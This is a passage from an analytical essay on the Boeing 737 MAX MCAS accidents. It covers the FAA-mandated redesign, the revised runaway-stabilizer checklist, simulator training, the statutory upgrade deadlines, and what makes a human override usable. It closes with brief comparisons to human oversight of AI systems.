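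Boeing had to adjust the monitor after test flights in which small differences between the two computers' data lit a STAB OUT OF TRIM warning when nothing was wrong. According to the FAA, Boeing changed the software so that the computers' calculations matched more closely.

Boeing also added a software copy of the column cutout. If a trim command opposes the elevator by more than a set amount, one of the computer's processors blocks the command, even if the physical switch at the base of the column has failed. MCAS bypasses this copy too. To make a false bypass less likely, Boeing had the computer send the bypass signal only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Maintenance crews must check the signal every 6,000 flight hours.

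### The column still does not stop MCAS

Two commenters asked for a column cutout more like the one on earlier 737s. The FAA replied that the older function "would not allow for MCAS activation", which is why Boeing had added the bypass. The FAA also said that the bypass lasts only for the "short duration" of an MCAS command, and that the two computers would detect a false command even during that time.

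The FAA explained that earlier 737s did not need the new monitor because their column cutout works all the time and protects them effectively. On the MAX, Boeing relies on software for the protection that a fairly simple switch provides on the NG.

The practical difference for the pilot is smaller than it was in 2018. A MAX pilot who pulls back during an MCAS command still does not stop the stabilizer, but the pull should now be enough to control the aircraft until the command ends. The table compares the pilots' four controls before and after the redesign:

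| Pilot's action | 737 NG | MAX as delivered | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the column | Stops nose-down trim | Does not stop MCAS, and the elevator can run out | Does not stop MCAS, but leaves enough elevator to control pitch |
| Press the thumb switches | Overrides automatic trim | Overrides MCAS, then resets it | Overrides MCAS, which can only finish its one command |
| Throw the cutout switches | Can stop automatic trim alone | Stops all electric trim | Stops all electric trim |
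| Turn the trim wheel | Works without electricity | Works without electricity | Same wheel, with a smaller mistrim expected |

### The FAA keeps the cutout switches

Many commenters wanted the NG's separate cutout switches back, so that a crew could stop automatic trim and still use the thumb switches. The FAA confirmed that the MAX's PRI and B/U switches were still in series, so either one cuts all electric trim, and it required no change. It reasoned that the software now shuts down MCAS by itself after a fault, so pilots keep their electric trim and don't need the cutout switches.

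This holds for the faults that the software detects. If a false command got past the monitors, the crew would have to use the cutout switches and would lose electric trim, as on the original MAX. The NG's arrangement would be better in that case, but it would make little difference if the motor had failed, because the thumb switches would be useless either way.

For crews who do lose electric trim, the FAA relied on its earlier finding that trim wheel forces were acceptable. It also rejected a separate off switch for MCAS and a procedure for extending the flaps. Extending the flaps would have stopped MCAS on either accident flight, but the FAA objected that doing so at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft harder to control. When the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, their aircraft was flying at 332 knots, much too fast to extend the flaps safely.

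Boeing rerouted some of the trim wiring because the wires for the motor's arming and direction signals ran too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule. A short circuit that reached both could have started a runaway. Boeing moved the arming wires in 12 places, which the FAA estimated would take up to 79 hours of work per aircraft. The rerouting did not change what the cutout switches do.

### The revised runaway stabilizer checklist

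The new checklist applies to continuous stabilizer movement, as before, but also to movement "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", which covers repeated bursts. The crew then works through these steps:

1. Hold the column firmly, and disengage the autopilot and autothrottle.
2. Control the aircraft's pitch with the column and its airspeed with the thrust levers.
3. Use the thumb switches to reduce the force on the column.
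4. If the runaway continues, move both cutout switches to CUTOUT.
5. If it still continues, grasp the trim wheel and hold it.
6. Trim by hand with the wheel, using both pilots if necessary. Flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn.

The second and third steps address the high thrust and the large mistrim that did most to keep the Ethiopian crew from recovering. The November 2018 instructions included using electric trim before the cutout only as an optional note. Pilots now have to memorize it as a step, along with controlling airspeed.

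The advice to slow down also settles whether to fly faster or slower with a nose-down mistrim, which Boeing's older training manuals had left open. In its comments to the FAA, Boeing said the revised checklist explains that a lower airspeed makes it easier to trim by hand.

The trade group Airlines for America and the Southwest pilots' union complained that the checklist had too many steps to memorize and suggested merging some of them. The FAA declined because pilots would still have had to perform the same actions, and its specialists thought pilots would be more likely to forget an action if a single step contained several.

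Three commenters, including Ethiopian Airlines and the British pilots' union, wanted a combined checklist for a runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed. Such a checklist would have suited both accident flights, whose crews faced the two problems together. The FAA answered that a checklist has to work for every possible failure. The agency had also watched several crews handle both problems at once and concluded that, mainly because of the new MCAS, it no longer mattered which checklist they did first.

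Boeing also made airspeed problems easier to work through. When an alert warns that the sensors or the airspeed displays disagree, the crew now goes to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, where they can find out which display is right without looking up pitch and thrust settings in a table.

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, but it appears only when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A difference of 7 degrees would switch off MCAS without triggering the alert, so the pilots would see only the warning for the Speed Trim System. The FAA explained that the alert also has to work at low speeds, where the readings naturally differ more.

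### Simulator training

In March 2019, an FAA board compared the NG and the MAX in simulators, using an early version of the new software. It found no difference in how the two aircraft handled and provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground training on MCAS. Boeing then changed the software several more times, and the FAA evaluated the training again.

The second evaluation took place in September 2020 with regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil, and with airline pilots of varied experience. This time, the regulators concluded that pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. According to the FAA, each pilot had to practise at least four things:

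- recovering from a stall, or the approach to one, while MCAS activates
- dealing with a runaway stabilizer that requires manual trim
- using each of Boeing's manual trim techniques, including both pilots turning the wheel together
- handling a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff that makes the airspeed unreliable

Pilots also had to study how airspeed and air loads affect the trim wheel.

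The training depends on simulators whose trim wheels take a realistic amount of force to turn, and the Ethiopian investigation had cast doubt on at least one simulator. The FAA took steps to verify that operators had checked the forces in every MAX simulator it approves. Operators may not teach manual trim in a simulator that fails the check. The FAA did not say how many simulators had failed.

### Silencing a false stall warning

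On Lion Air 043, the captain's stick shaker gave a false stall warning for about 96 minutes. Several pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the United Arab Emirates' regulator asked for a procedure to silence false stick shaker warnings by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that silencing a false warning was desirable, so it tested the idea.

Six FAA pilots, from 5 feet 6 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, worked through 42 test cases in two simulators. They eventually managed to pull the right breaker, but they couldn't do it with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and it took too much attention away from flying. One pilot had to leave his seat and took a long time to find the breaker. The FAA also found that in one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker but caused new problems that were hard to identify.

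The FAA concluded that pulling the breaker was riskier than putting up with the noise. It had rated a false stick shaker as "major", meaning it adds to the crew's workload without stopping them from flying safely. EASA and Canada's regulator disagreed with the FAA about the procedure and allowed their crews to pull the breaker.

The tests gave strong evidence against using this breaker, but they also showed that the MAX lacked a proper way to silence the warning. A switch within reach of both pilots would have avoided nearly all the problems the FAA's pilots had.

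### A third source and the legal deadlines

Congress dealt with both the missing switch and the missing third angle-of-attack value in a December 2022 spending law. An earlier law had given Boeing until the end of that year to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the shortest and longest versions of the aircraft, without a more modern crew-alerting system. Boeing was going to miss the deadline, so Congress removed it for these two models and in return required safety improvements across the whole MAX family.

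The law requires a synthetic angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts. The system calculates the angle of attack from other measurements, so it needs no third vane on the nose. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus the angle of its flight path. If the nose is 10 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 6 degrees, the angle of attack is about 4 degrees, so a vane that reads 25 degrees is almost certainly wrong.

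With this third value, the aircraft can identify which vane has failed, as commenters had wanted in 2020. The shutoff for overspeed alerts would also have been useful on the Ethiopian flight, where the overspeed warning sounded for more than two minutes. Both improvements reduce the false warnings and noise that make it harder for a crew to notice the stabilizer moving, but neither gives pilots a new way to stop it.

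False stall warnings were still a concern in 2026. That August, the FAA proposed a directive on 737 angle-of-attack sensors after investigators traced false stick-shaker events on the MD-90, an older airliner, to frozen vanes (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*).

Congress tied the deadlines to the certification of the MAX 10. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, which did not start the clock, and the MAX 10 on 20 October. The second approval set off new safety requirements for the MAX fleet, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The deadlines apply to aircraft registered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). They work out as follows:

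| Aircraft | Time allowed after MAX 10 certification | Date | What happens without the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly built MAX, any model | 1 year | 20 October 2027 | The FAA may not issue its first airworthiness certificate |
| MAX already in service | 3 years | 20 October 2029 | Airlines may not fly it |

In early December 2026, the compliance period had been running for about six weeks, so no airline was yet legally required to have modified its aircraft. A MAX that Boeing delivers before October 2027 can also enter service without the improvements and receive them later. For airlines outside the United States, the requirements depend on their own regulators.

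Neither new model was carrying passengers yet. Boeing was days away from delivering the first MAX 7 to Southwest Airlines, and commercial flights were expected to begin the following spring (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*). The MAX 10 had 1,555 orders from more than 30 customers. Its first customer is the Canadian airline WestJet, and Canada's regulator expected to approve the aircraft within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expected MAX 10 deliveries to begin in 2027.

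## How an operator can be in command and still unable to intervene

US rules give the captain responsibility for operating the aircraft and final authority over how to do it. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that regulators have kept this rule for decades, although software now controls the aircraft for most of a typical flight. The captains of the two accident flights were in command until the end. They had four controls that could oppose MCAS, and there is no sign that any of them was broken. Neither crew recovered, so authority and working controls were not enough.

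### What a usable override requires

An override is usable only if five things are true when the operator needs it:

1. The operator can detect that something needs stopping.
2. The operator knows which control will stop it and how that control behaves in the present situation.
3. The operator can reach and use the control before the problem outgrows it.
4. The control has enough physical authority. The operator is strong enough to move it, and moving it changes the outcome.
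5. Using the control does not take away another one that the operator still needs.

The problem was hard to detect on both accident flights because one false sensor reading set off several warnings at once, and none of them was for MCAS. US certification rules require alerts to help a crew identify a fault and choose the right action, even when several alerts appear together. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. It compared the two crews with the pilots of Air France 447, whose Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not lead them to the right procedure.

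Pilots need to know what a control does in the current situation, which may differ from what it usually does. A pilot who came to the MAX from the NG would expect a hard pull on the column to stop nose-down trim. But pulling the column did not stop trim commanded by MCAS, and a pilot who relied on it lost time while the mistrim grew.

A pilot's ability to intervene depends partly on how close the control is. One FAA pilot had to leave his seat to find the stick shaker's circuit breaker. The cutout switches were close to both pilots, but the crew of Lion Air 043 took more than two minutes to use them because they first had to work out that the stabilizer was the problem.

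Physical authority can fail in two ways. Even if a pilot is strong enough to pull the column all the way back, the elevator may not be able to counteract the stabilizer. The trim wheel can bring the stabilizer all the way back, but the pilot may not be strong enough to turn it.

An override can also become unusable within a minute or two. Based on the rig tests and Boeing's calculation, the Ethiopian first officer would have needed about three times as much force to turn the trim wheel as he would have less than two minutes earlier, just before MCAS activated.

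### The four controls compared

The table applies these conditions to the MAX as Boeing delivered it:

| Control | What it stopped | What it left uncorrected | What limited it | Hardest condition to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column pull | The nose from dropping, while enough elevator travel remained; ordinary automatic trim, but not MCAS | The mistrim, which kept growing during each MCAS command | Elevator travel and the pilots' strength | Physical authority |
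| Thumb switches | MCAS, for as long as a pilot pressed them; they also reversed its movement | The false sensor reading, so MCAS returned five seconds after release | Slower than MCAS, so the pilot had to hold them for an unusually long time | Knowledge of how long to trim and what to do next |
| Cutout switches | All electric trim, including every later MCAS command | The mistrim at the moment of the cutout | The crew had to recognize a runaway first | Keeping the other controls |
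| Trim wheel | A moving stabilizer, if someone held the wheel | Any mistrim that the crew did not have time or strength to crank out | About 15 turns per degree, with a force that rose with speed and mistrim | Physical authority and time |

The thumb switches came closest to meeting all five conditions. They were already under the pilot's thumb, needed almost no strength and could correct the mistrim as well as stop it from growing. But the pilot had to hold them until the column was light and then flip the cutout switches within five seconds. Before the Lion Air crash, nobody had told pilots about that time limit.

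### How working controls can fail in sequence

A manufacturer can test each of these controls separately, from a given starting condition, and find that it works. But in an emergency, the starting condition for each control is the situation the previous one left behind.

Whether the crew can intervene depends mostly on mistrim and airspeed, and each control works at only some combinations of the two. Testing the controls one at a time shows the range in which each works, but when the crew switch from one control to the next, they may already be outside the next one's range.

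This is roughly what happened on the Ethiopian flight. The captain's short trim inputs left the aircraft out of trim, the cutout switches locked in the mistrim while the aircraft accelerated, and the manual trim wheel was then probably too hard to turn to be of much use.

The FAA's flight test guide made this kind of dependence easy to miss. It assumed that a pilot would immediately trim away any heavy column force after a failure, so such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration", as the NTSB quotes it. An assessor could therefore accept a heavy column because the pilot would soon relieve it with the thumb switches. The cutout switches also left the aircraft easy to fly only if a pilot had already trimmed it with the thumb switches, and the wheel was easy to turn only under the same condition.

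As a hypothetical example, suppose each of four controls fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. But if the first control fails one time in ten and each later control fails half the time once the one before it has failed, all four fail together once in 80 emergencies, or 125 times as often.

Nobody had good figures for such a calculation on the MAX. A 2002 study by the FAA and the aviation industry found that no methods existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but that certification still did not require them.

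The underlying weakness, Lemme writes on Satcom Guru, is that when a single computer channel runs a function, its monitor "is usually the pilot", who has to notice a false command and stop it. When two channels must agree, one faulty channel produces no movement, and the pilot only has to manage without the function. The redesigned MAX is closer to this arrangement because its two computers check each other's trim commands.

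### Matching authority to ability

Human-factors researchers have terms for this mismatch between command and control. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, connects meaningful human control with ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. Engineers have also applied this approach to highly automated cars. Ability means having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what someone may do, and responsibility is what others will hold them accountable for. Control is their actual influence on events.

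The central rule is that people should have authority over whatever they are responsible for, and the ability to use that authority. It would be unfair to blame them for something they couldn't change, and unwise to give them power they can't use properly.

The rule clearly fits the pilots' side of the MAX accidents. Their formal authority stayed the same throughout both flights, but their ability to use it shrank as the mistrim grew. After the cutout, the Ethiopian captain still had the authority to retrim the aircraft, but the trim motor had no power and the first officer could not retrim it with the manual trim wheel.

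The rule is even more useful when applied to MCAS. The software could move the stabilizer far enough to overpower the elevator but relied on only one sensor, so its authority far exceeded its ability to detect the aircraft's actual situation. An engineer using this rule would have had a reason to add a second sensor or limit the stabilizer's movement without predicting how any pilot would react.

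This approach also distinguishes between too much control and too little. On Lion Air 610, MCAS and the pilots both had strong control of the stabilizer, and their inputs nearly cancelled out for several minutes. After the cutout on the Ethiopian flight, neither MCAS nor the pilots had effective control of it.

Handovers between people and machines are another weak point. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car kept control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the steering wheel and pressure on a pedal. On the MAX, automatic trim could resume five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switches, even if the pilot had done nothing else to hand control back.

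The rule is harder to apply as a certification test because it does not specify how to measure ability, which changed from second to second on these flights. Designers also sometimes break it on purpose. HAVEit's engineers let drivers override emergency braking even when the drivers could not react in time, because the law required it.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" of such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what this meant. The paper argues that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may influence part of a process yet lack the information or options to influence what matters. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

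Tracking means that a system's behaviour changes with the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For MCAS, the factual part has two halves:

- If the angle of attack were dangerously high, MCAS would register it as high.
- If the angle of attack were not high, MCAS would not register it as high.

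On both accident flights, MCAS behaved as if the aircraft were close to a stall when it was not. The redesigned software addresses this directly by comparing two sensors.

It is harder to say whether MCAS tracked the pilots' reasons. Pulling on the column did not interrupt it, but pressing the thumb switches always did. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains a helpful distinction with the example of a self-driving car. The car may respond well to immediate reasons, such as the need to brake for a pedestrian, and still fail to follow the driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly. MCAS likewise responded to each press of the thumb switches, but not to the pilots' purpose in pressing them, which was to keep the aircraft in trim.

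Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may track its designers' reasons instead of its operator's, and Boeing could use this as a defense. The column bypass did serve the designers' purpose in a tight turn. But no designer wanted MCAS to push an aircraft into the ground because of a broken sensor, so on these flights it failed to track the designers' reasons as well as the pilots'.

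Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them accountable for its effects. In one of the philosophers' examples, no one meets both parts of this condition. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

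Similarly, some engineers on the MAX knew that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could issue repeated commands, and they expected pilots to cope. The pilots were responsible for the flight but did not know that MCAS existed. Michael Teal, who approved MCAS as chief project engineer, did not know about either weakness. The tracing condition requires someone to be "in a position to" understand the system. Teal could have asked his engineers, so on a generous reading Boeing met the condition even though no one understood the whole system. A stricter reading, which requires someone to actually understand it, would be a much better safeguard.

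Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that pilots have a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots can't do this alone, so designers have a matching duty not to make the check unduly difficult. Boeing made the check very difficult by leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Even after the Lion Air crash, a pilot who studied the new instructions carefully would not have learned that MCAS bypassed the column cutout.

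The two conditions do not limit how much force or time an intervention may take. Even if Boeing had fully explained MCAS to every pilot, they might still have been unable to turn the manual trim wheel.

### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where, after an accident, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

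She expects this to happen most often soon after a highly publicized accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press did not report the overdoses until almost two years after the first one. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the machine's operators largely escaped blame.

Parts of the MAX story fit the concept well. The accidents drew enormous attention, the pilots knew something was wrong but lacked important information, and MCAS responded to a high angle-of-attack reading as Boeing had designed it to. Even before the accidents, Boeing's "major" rating for a false MCAS command also relied on pilots to absorb the failure, although they did not know about the system.

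The pilots were blamed at first, but Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators and the House committee all strongly criticized the design, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about twenty months. The American and French agencies faulted the Ethiopian crew but accepted that MCAS had started the accident.

Criticism of a crew creates a moral crumple zone only if it concerns something the crew had little control over. It would be unfair to blame the Ethiopian first officer for failing to turn the wheel. It is more reasonable to criticize the captain's short trim inputs, because the thumb switches worked and he could have held them longer. Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety expert whom Elish quotes, argued in 1974 that investigators should replace the single label "pilot error" with categories such as error "induced by design of aircraft". The short inputs would fit that category, since a few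 seconds of trim is normal on almost every other flight.

Operators may see their own part in an accident differently from how the public sees it. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in a simulated drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than overseers who had one. These findings concern how responsible people feel, so they do not settle how much blame people deserve.

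### The case for automation that resists

The pilots could override MCAS. Their thumb switches had priority over it throughout both flights, and the crew of Lion Air 043, who had never heard of MCAS, landed safely after using the cutout switches and the manual trim wheel.

There is also a good argument against making automation give way too easily. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and emergency pumps had started automatically. According to Elish, the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Airbus flight computers normally prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft, but on Air France 447 this protection disengaged when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up into a stall that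 killed all 228 people on board.

Boeing's column bypass follows this logic, because MCAS was meant to discourage pilots from pulling too hard near a stall. Requiring a separate, deliberate action to stop MCAS was a reasonable idea.

The argument depends, though, on how much harm an override can do and how reliable the automation's information is. At Three Mile Island, the core needed the pumps. Tests after the MAX accidents showed that the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS, so a pilot who wrongly disabled it would have lost fairly little. MCAS also could not detect that its sensor was wrong, and it kept trimming on false data. The Airbus computers at least withdrew when their airspeed data became unreliable, even though the crew then handled the aircraft badly. Because disabling MCAS risked so little and the system relied on such weak evidence, it should have been easy to overrule.

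### Comparisons with the oversight of AI

Several recent works use the MAX as a warning about AI. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, treats MCAS as a failed hierarchy of control between humans and machines, and rightly points to the force that manual trim required. But Tallam overlooks the thumb switches in claiming that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override." Tallam also recommends systems that learn from corrections, whereas Boeing repaired MCAS, a program with fixed rules, by adding a sensor comparison and firm limits. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) argues from the accidents that automation must always allow people to override it. The MAX met that standard on paper, so the standard is too weak. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*,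 compare AI companies that set and check their own safety rules with Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. This comparison does not depend on how the controls worked, and they acknowledge that failures in physical machines are easier to inspect than those in AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no safety decision should rest on a single unchecked source of data, which is the narrowest of these lessons and the one the accidents support most directly.

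The comparison is weakest where the MAX's problems were physical, since nobody overseeing an AI agent has to pull a control column with 100 pounds of force. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a different problem, in which people who approve an agent's actions all day stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills they need to judge its work. The fifth condition carries over better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. The Ethiopian crew had enough of all four to stop MCAS with the cutout switches, but the switches also disabled the motor they needed to retrim. Anyone designing a way to shut down an AI system would also have to check what else the shutdown disables.
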